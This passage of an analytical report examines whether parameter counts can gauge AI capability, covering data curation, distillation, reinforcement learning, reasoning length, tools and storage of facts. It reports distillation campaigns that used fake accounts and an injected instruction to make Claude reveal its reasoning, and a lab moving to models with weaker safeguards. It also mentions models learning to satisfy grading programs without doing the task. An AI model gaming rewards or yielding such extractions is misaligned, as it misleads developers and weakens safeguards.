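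How long a parameter threshold remains useful depends on how quickly followers can match a given capability with fewer parameters, because the threshold stops working even if the small model learned from a stronger one.

The cost of running models, which depends partly on their active parameters, shows a similar difference. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition explain part of this, and they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The price of a new capability may therefore fall fastest soon after the capability appears, when regulators have begun to worry about it.

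### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced from 2017 onwards. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, gave a 352-fold saving.

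They estimate that the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. At very small amounts of compute, all the improvements they considered together gave a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate. The largest Transformer in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models depend on a long extrapolation, which Ho calls heroic.

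Gundlach and colleagues' result is about small amounts of compute, but models with few parameters are now often trained with much more. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than 50 times the compute to which they extended their trend. Today's small models can therefore benefit from gains that appear only with large amounts of training compute.

But the two largest of those gains have already happened. Almost every recent small model is a Transformer whose developer knows the Chinchilla result, so neither change can make next year's small models much better. Without another change as large as the Transformer, algorithms alone may improve small models by about 1.6-fold a year, the speedrun's rate.

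Steven Byrnes is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, leaving aside the Transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. A commenter replied, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that DeepMind's Gopher of 2021 needed only about a tenth as much compute as two open model families of 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage. None of the three learned from a stronger model's outputs. If the comparison is fair, details that developers don't publish, probably including some about the training text, can save as much compute as all the improvements Byrnes counts.

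### Better data

A raw collection of web pages contains many copies of the same page, along with menus, advertising and spam. Deduplication removes the copies, so that the model doesn't spend compute on text it has already learned, and filtering removes poor text. Early filters used crude signs of quality. For example, OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens, kept pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections start from broad web crawls and use a trained classifier to score each page. FineWeb-Edu selects educational material, and UltraFineWeb's classifier predicts which text will improve a model.

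Developers can also have a model write training text. The model can rewrite a rambling web page as clear prose or as questions with answers, or it can write new exercises. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known in 2023. The first had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on filtered code and on textbook passages and exercises that a larger OpenAI model had written. It beat many much larger models on short programming problems.

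*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), by the technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, is the best controlled comparison of data with algorithms. They trained models on the combinations of seven published recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's in 2025, and seven text collections from the same years, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Between 2019 and 2025, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

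Together, the gains came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. Patel and Han also varied model size, choosing the best size for each compute budget. Their largest budget was 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough for a model of about 290 million parameters under the Chinchilla rule, so the result may not hold for models with billions of parameters.

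The closest thing to a test of better data at a fixed model size is a set of GPT-2 reproductions by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Gundlach discusses in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Karpathy's 124-million-parameter model matched the original's HellaSwag score after fewer than ten billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, about a tenth of what OpenAI probably used. For the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the reduction in tokens was three- to fourfold. Part of the reduction comes from having more text, because OpenAI had little and repeated it many times. Gundlach suspects that better quality alone reduced the tokens needed two- to fourfold, but he warns that FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag more closely than OpenAI's text did.

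The larger saving for the smaller model fits Patel and Han's argument that a small model has little room, so poor text crowds out useful text, while a large model can absorb almost anything. Data curation may therefore help models below a parameter threshold more than those above it.

Much of the disagreement about the pace of progress comes from what each estimate includes:

| Comparison | Yearly saving in compute | Includes better data | Includes models trained on stronger models' outputs |
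|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun model of 124 million parameters, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | No | No |
| Patel and Han's small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | Yes | No |
| Leading models on Ho and colleagues' scale | 6-fold | Yes | No |
| Scher's cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Yes | Yes |

Researchers disagree about how much of the progress comes from better data. Karpathy's program nanochat matches GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guessed that this 600-fold saving combined a factor of six from cheaper hardware, eight from data, five from learning algorithms and 2.5 from software tuning. On those figures, data accounts for a little under half of the non-hardware saving on a logarithmic scale. Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent algorithms are both important to the progress of leading models, but isn't sure that they fully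 explain it. A reasonable estimate for small models is that data accounts for between half and two-thirds of the progress, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment at the scale of leading models.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that better data accounts for a large share of algorithmic progress, before anyone had run an experiment to measure that share. His main example was Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes this almost entirely to data that Qwen3's developers chose to match the skills that benchmarks test. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures. On this view, better data gives a small model the skills its developer selects, and its score on a general benchmark is weak evidence of its other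 skills.

Developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far, and most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Developers can add to the stock by having a stronger model write text for whatever skill the small model lacks.

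## Distillation from larger models

In distillation, researchers train a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This can greatly shorten the time between a large model gaining a skill and a small one matching it, though the small model's ability is still limited. How long a parameter threshold remains useful therefore depends partly on who has access to strong models.

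### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out the standard form of the method. It observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier looking at a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot". A student model trained on all these probabilities, rather than on the correct label alone, can also learn which things resemble each other.

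A model first produces a raw score z for each possible answer, or for each possible next token in a language model. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the student learns more from the unlikely answers. Suppose a language model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives 90% to Canberra, 9% to Sydney and 1% to Melbourne. At a temperature of 2, these become about 70%, 22% and 7%.

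The student then trains on a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−ln q(correct)] + λ × T² × [−Σ p_i ln q_i]

p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The first term is the ordinary loss at temperature 1. The second term, with both models at temperature T, is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

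Hinton and his co-authors tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities on images of other digits.

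### Copying text and reasoning

Matching probabilities requires the teacher's full output at every token, and the two models need compatible vocabularies. A customer of a closed model usually receives only text, so developers often use a simpler method:

1. They collect questions that call for the skill they want.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably with its working.
3. They discard poor answers, including wrong ones where they can check.
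4. The student trains to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in ordinary training.

The working is called a reasoning trace, and it can contain much more information than the answer. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a sample trace for finding a positive whole number n that makes n⁴ + 289 a perfect square. The model calls the square m², rewrites the problem as (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, tries the factor pairs of 289 and reaches n = 12. A student model trained only on the answer, 12, would learn almost nothing about how to solve other problems.

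In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion total parameters, along with six distilled models. It made the distilled models by training existing Qwen and Llama models of 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters for two to three passes over 800,000 samples. Even if every sample had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, three passes would come to about 79 billion tokens. Training the largest distilled model on that many tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute used to train Llama 3 70B, so it would add very little to the total measured against a compute threshold.

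*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled models outperformed the models they started from, and that the two largest beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also tried training small models directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but the distilled models did better, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

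Other developers then gave the models distilled from R1 more reinforcement learning. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects these models' scores on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems. The table below also includes DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its reasoning training.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
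|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion total, 37 billion active | 39.2% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion total, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, with further reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 43.1% | 87.8% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS, with further reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 59.1% | not listed |
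| Skywork-OR1-32B, with further reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 79.7% | not listed |

Within five months of R1's release, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had outscored DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, and one with 32 billion had nearly matched R1. The 32-billion model has a twentieth of R1's total parameters but nearly as many active ones. AIME tests competition mathematics, the skill that the extra training targeted, and these scores don't show that the small models matched the large ones at anything else.

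### On-policy distillation

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. One early slip can take it into text unlike anything it has trained on. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text itself. As *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the method, the student attempts a question, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that attempt. Training then pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

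loss = average over the attempt of D(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A common choice is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), again with p for the teacher and q for the student. Suppose the teacher gives 50% to one continuation of a proof, 49.9% to another and 0.1% to a blunder. A student that always chooses the first continuation has a penalty of ln 2, about 0.7, while one that splits its choices evenly between the first continuation and the blunder has a penalty of about 3.1. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this loss penalizes a student for producing text to which the teacher gives low probability, but hardly penalizes it for ignoring some of the teacher's options. That probably suits small models, which can learn one sound method and leave out the rest.

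Developers have begun to use the method earlier in training. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a student continues passages of ordinary training text for up to 512 tokens and learns from a fixed teacher's probabilities, so the developer needs no answer key. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of self-distillation that developers can use without a stronger teacher. A copy of the student reviews the student's attempts with extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to match the copy without that information.

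### What a student can't learn

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the largest controlled study of distillation in pretraining up to that time, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In simplified form, their law is

student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher gets better. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Beyond some point the rise outweighs the drop, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. The best teacher for a weak student is weaker than the best teacher for a strong student.

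In experiments comparing distillation with ordinary pretraining, distillation did better when a teacher already existed and the student's training budget was modest. Ordinary pretraining always caught up given enough data and compute, though larger students needed a larger budget to do so. For a parameter threshold, this suggests that distillation lets a small model reach a given loss sooner but doesn't lower the best loss a model of that size can reach. However, the experiments measured prediction of web text, which contains few long reasoning traces, so distilling a reasoning model may add skills that more pretraining would supply only very slowly.

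An older objection is that student models copy a larger model's style more readily than its ability. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models hardly closed the gap on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on tasks that the ChatGPT answers covered well.

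The R1 students are good evidence that this was not a general law, since a model can't get a competition problem right by sounding confident. Their training data included the working as well as the answers, which probably explains much of the difference. The problem remains, though. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher may prefer a different token from the student's because it leads to a solution or merely because of phrasing, and that the teacher's probabilities alone don't show which. It therefore measures whether the teacher puts more weight than the student on tokens that lead to correct answers.

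Distillation can also transfer skills beyond the subjects of the copied text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distilling a frontier model can help another model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. Anthropic gives no model sizes or scores for this finding and has a commercial interest in discouraging copying, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, removing dangerous subjects from the training text won't reliably keep a student model from becoming dangerous.

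### How access sets the delay

Distillation lets a developer give a small model a new skill by training it on the outputs of a suitable larger model, without having to discover a training method that works at the smaller size. DeepSeek released small models distilled from R1 on the same day as R1 itself, so the delay between the large model and the small ones can be zero for a developer who owns the large one.

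For developers who don't own the larger model, the speed of distillation depends on access to it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax was copying Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba collected almost three million exchanges a day at its peak. At that rate, it would take less than seven hours to collect as many exchanges as there were samples in R1's distillation set, although many exchanges would be unsuitable for training.

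Training, testing and releasing a model take longer than collecting the teacher's outputs. Just Security, a law and policy journal, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. It cites a suggestion from the Brookings Institution that large-scale distillation may partly explain how they stay so close with much less compute. That lag is for models of any size, but once a strong open-weight model exists, anyone with enough hardware can use it to train smaller ones, including by on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probabilities.

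### The dispute over unauthorised copying

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which gives a student model feedback on its own attempts without access to the teacher model's probabilities. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had replied publicly by the time of publication.

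In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. Its September report gave much higher numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
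| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. Claude normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning in the answer, then used the text to train several Qwen models. Anthropic also says Zhipu set out to copy cyber skills, gave up on Anthropic's best public model because of its safeguards, and switched to models with weaker safeguards.

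The NSA, CISA and the FBI backed the general accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026. They named six firms and called distillation the core of those firms' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both sources came out months after the original R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

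China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, the state-run *Global Times* reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

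The reply disputes the legal basis of the accusations and the word "attack" more than the exchange counts. Those counts come from Anthropic alone, and they are a poor measure of what the student models learned, since some of the traffic had other uses. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't show how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation.

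Access controls may slow this kind of copying. EconoTimes reports that, in an early estimate in October, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million of 151 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used for its six student models.

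## Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

A developer with no stronger model to copy can still make a model more capable without adding parameters. Reinforcement learning after pretraining adjusts the model's existing parameters. Longer reasoning uses more computation on each answer, and tools let the model search, run code and check its work. Longer reasoning and tools don't change the parameters, so a model can become more capable after a regulator has measured it.

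### Rewarding correct solutions

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as its training data would. Reinforcement learning then trains it to produce answers that work. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. The developer collects problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or code that has to pass tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, choosing tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ.
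3. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes the better-than-average attempts more probable and the others less probable.

Each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of ln(probability of the attempt)

The gradient is the direction of change that would make the attempt more likely. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or dropping an approach that isn't working, become more common without anyone having to write example solutions.

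If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so each attempt gets zero weight and the model learns nothing from that problem. Weak models fail every attempt on more problems, which is probably one reason DeepSeek's small models learned more from R1's solutions than from reinforcement learning alone.

A model can also learn to satisfy the grading program without doing the task. Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, has warned that heavy training can amplify a flaw in even one reward, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

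### Equal pretraining loss, different scores

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but both recently published the models' pretraining losses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's first, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposes loss as a basis for shared limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also gives the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows these scores beside those in Epoch AI's public index.

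| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 to 129.4, depending on the version |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses aren't comparable, because each company measures on its own data and in its own units. For OpenAI's models, a loss of 0.904 means a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and GPT-4.5's 0.876 means about 42%. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes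 loss sets a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it opposes the limit OpenAI proposed, and most of the benchmarks in its index are its own. But the public index ranks the models in the same order and gives each a score within three points of Anthropic's. The two indexes are only partly independent, because Anthropic built its version from Epoch AI's code and much of Epoch AI's data, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

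Equal loss doesn't prove equal size, because in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. OpenAI probably built o1 from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, and the three Sonnets probably share one too. That would explain the identical losses and make the models within each group the same size, but the loss figures alone can't establish it.

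Open-weight models fill this gap because their sizes are public. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, each with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8 on the public index, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.2 all have 671 billion total parameters, but V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, R1 scored 139.7 a month later, and V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025. Some of that 13-point gain may come from changes other than reinforcement learning, but none came from a higher parameter count.

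Neither Kaplan's comparison nor the open-weight one separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning taught o1, o3 and R1 to write long chains of reasoning before answering, so their scores reflect both the training and the extra computation at run time.

### The pace since reasoning models

OpenAI's loss figures suggest that most of its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. On the public index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-5.2 153.3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which may distort comparisons of models from before and after the change but doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3.

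Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch fitted one straight line through 13 reasoning models that held the record when they came out, and another through 10 earlier record-holders, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. For simplicity, it counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

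The two lines mostly cover different years, so the gap between them also reflects other changes, such as larger training budgets. The comparison is cleaner for the few months when developers were releasing both kinds of model. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about four points higher.

It is debatable how much capability an ECI point represents. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where equal intervals don't necessarily mean equal differences in ability. It also notes that the choice of benchmarks depends on what current models can do, so an apparent acceleration in 2024 could partly reflect a change in the tests. The comparisons between models of the same size support the same conclusion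 without depending on a trend over time.

Pretraining has also started improving quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The ECI's growth hasn't sped up nearly as much, according to a 凤凰网 report that cites METR's analysis. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning therefore explain most of OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 but a smaller share this year.

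### More computation per answer

A model can spend extra computation at run time in three ways, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* distinguishes:

- It can write one longer chain of reasoning before answering.
- It can write many complete answers, from which a program picks the most common one or the one that passes a check.
- It can search over partial answers, dropping weak beginnings and extending strong ones.

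Writing many answers helps most when checking is cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 7% of the time would have about a 52% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The gain is smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts also help little when nobody can tell which one succeeded, so they suit code that passes or fails a test much better than advice on a laboratory procedure.

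Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured the effect of longer chains at a fixed size. They tested two models of 32 billion parameters, one of them distilled from DeepSeek's R1, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They cut off the model's reasoning at a set number of tokens, and if it tried to stop early they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The R1 model's accuracy changed as follows:

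| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Accuracy nearly doubled with no change in the parameters, although it took 24 times as many tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues describe one fixed answer per problem at each length, but no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 28.2%, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

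The decline at 16,000 tokens applies to a single reasoning chain. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested several methods on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. No single method was best in every case, but performance kept rising with the compute budget when each model used the method that worked best for it.

### Tools and the software around a model

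A language model only produces text, so developers surround it with a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that acts on that text. The program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. When the model writes a request to use one, such as a command to search files, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

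Small models seem to have the most to gain from tools, since tools can supply what they lack. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) tested this on nine open-weight models. Each model received a description of a problem in a real Python project and had to list the functions that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if its first ten entries included all of those functions.

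| Access to the project | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| Text search and file reading | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| The same, plus search by meaning and a map of the code | 21.4% | 31.4% |

The extra tools almost doubled the small model's score and raised the large model's by less than a tenth. With all the tools, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model that had no access to the project. It scored below the 32-billion-parameter model that could search and read files, though the size of the gap depended on the wording of the instructions.

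Bellam also gave the models fake tools that looked identical to the real ones but returned random code. The fake tools didn't help, and they made two of the small models worse, so the real tools' benefit came from the information they returned. Some of the small models' gain was more trivial, because the real tools print function names in the required format and the models can copy them.

A small model can also fail to use what a tool returns. When Bellam placed the right function in the first search result, the 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly about three-fifths as often as the 32-billion-parameter model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model did so about a fifth as often.

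Tools can even make an answer worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a web search returned a wrong value and the model used it instead of the correct one it had stored. In other cases the search found nothing and the model gave no answer. Reasoning before each action prevented some errors. Without it, one model kept calling a nonexistent video tool until it ran out of turns.

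New tools can make a parameter threshold stop working even if no one trains a new model. If someone writes a better harness for a nine-billion-parameter model that has been public for a year, the model may gain a dangerous capability that day.

### Long tasks and the cost of many attempts

These gains are smaller on work that takes many steps. If each step succeeds with probability q and one mistake ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability q^n. A model that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one that is 95% reliable finishes it about 0.6% of the time, although the two would look nearly equal on a single question. A harness that detects mistakes and lets the model retry makes failure less likely, but the model still has to understand what went wrong.

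There is little direct evidence on how small models perform on long tasks. Bellam's tasks allowed at most 30 turns and required models only to locate the problem. Even so, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 12B submitted no answer in more than half of its runs.

Repeated attempts also cost money, though less for a small model. Ten attempts by a model with three billion active parameters take about as much computation as one attempt of the same length by a model with 30 billion. By the formula above, the small model needs to succeed on only about 7% of its attempts to match a single attempt by a larger model that succeeds half the time. This holds only if the attempts are independent and something can recognise success, and repetition doesn't help if the small model never succeeds.

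Extra reasoning does least for questions that depend on a stored fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, gpt-oss-20b, gained 3 to 5 percentage points on one test between the low and medium settings. At the high setting it used more than twice as many tokens and gained nothing more.

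## Factual knowledge, which still depends on size

A model can multiply two numbers that weren't in its training data because it has learned a method, but no amount of reasoning will give it the year a small university opened if its parameters don't store that year. Parameter counts may therefore still measure how much factual knowledge a model can hold, even though they have become a poor guide to its other capabilities.

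### How many bits a parameter can hold

Storing one of M equally likely answers takes log₂ M bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to measure how much models can store. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, so it took about 16 bits, and all six details together took about 47 bits per person. Because the values were random, a model could only get them right by storing them.

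Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored, then divided that by its parameter count. The result was about 2 bits per parameter for models of different sizes and designs when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. It fell to 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The number of bits memorised is

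bits in the random data − Σ −log₂(probability the model gives to each correct token)

As the dataset grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

The two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can give in answer to a question, while Morris and colleagues counted anything that helped a model reproduce its training data. Morris and colleagues took their capacity measurements from models with fewer than seven million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) later reported only 0.78 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the set-up, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to parameter count.

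| Bits per parameter | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 3.1 billion bits (0.4 gigabytes) | 0.78 trillion bits (98 gigabytes) |
| 2 | 8 billion bits (1 gigabyte) | 2 trillion bits (250 gigabytes) |
| 3.6 | 14.4 billion bits (1.8 gigabytes) | 3.6 trillion bits (450 gigabytes) |

Real models store fewer facts than this, because they also need parameters for language and skills, and because ordinary web text mentions most obscure facts only a few times. Junk in the training text also reduces capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to twofold.

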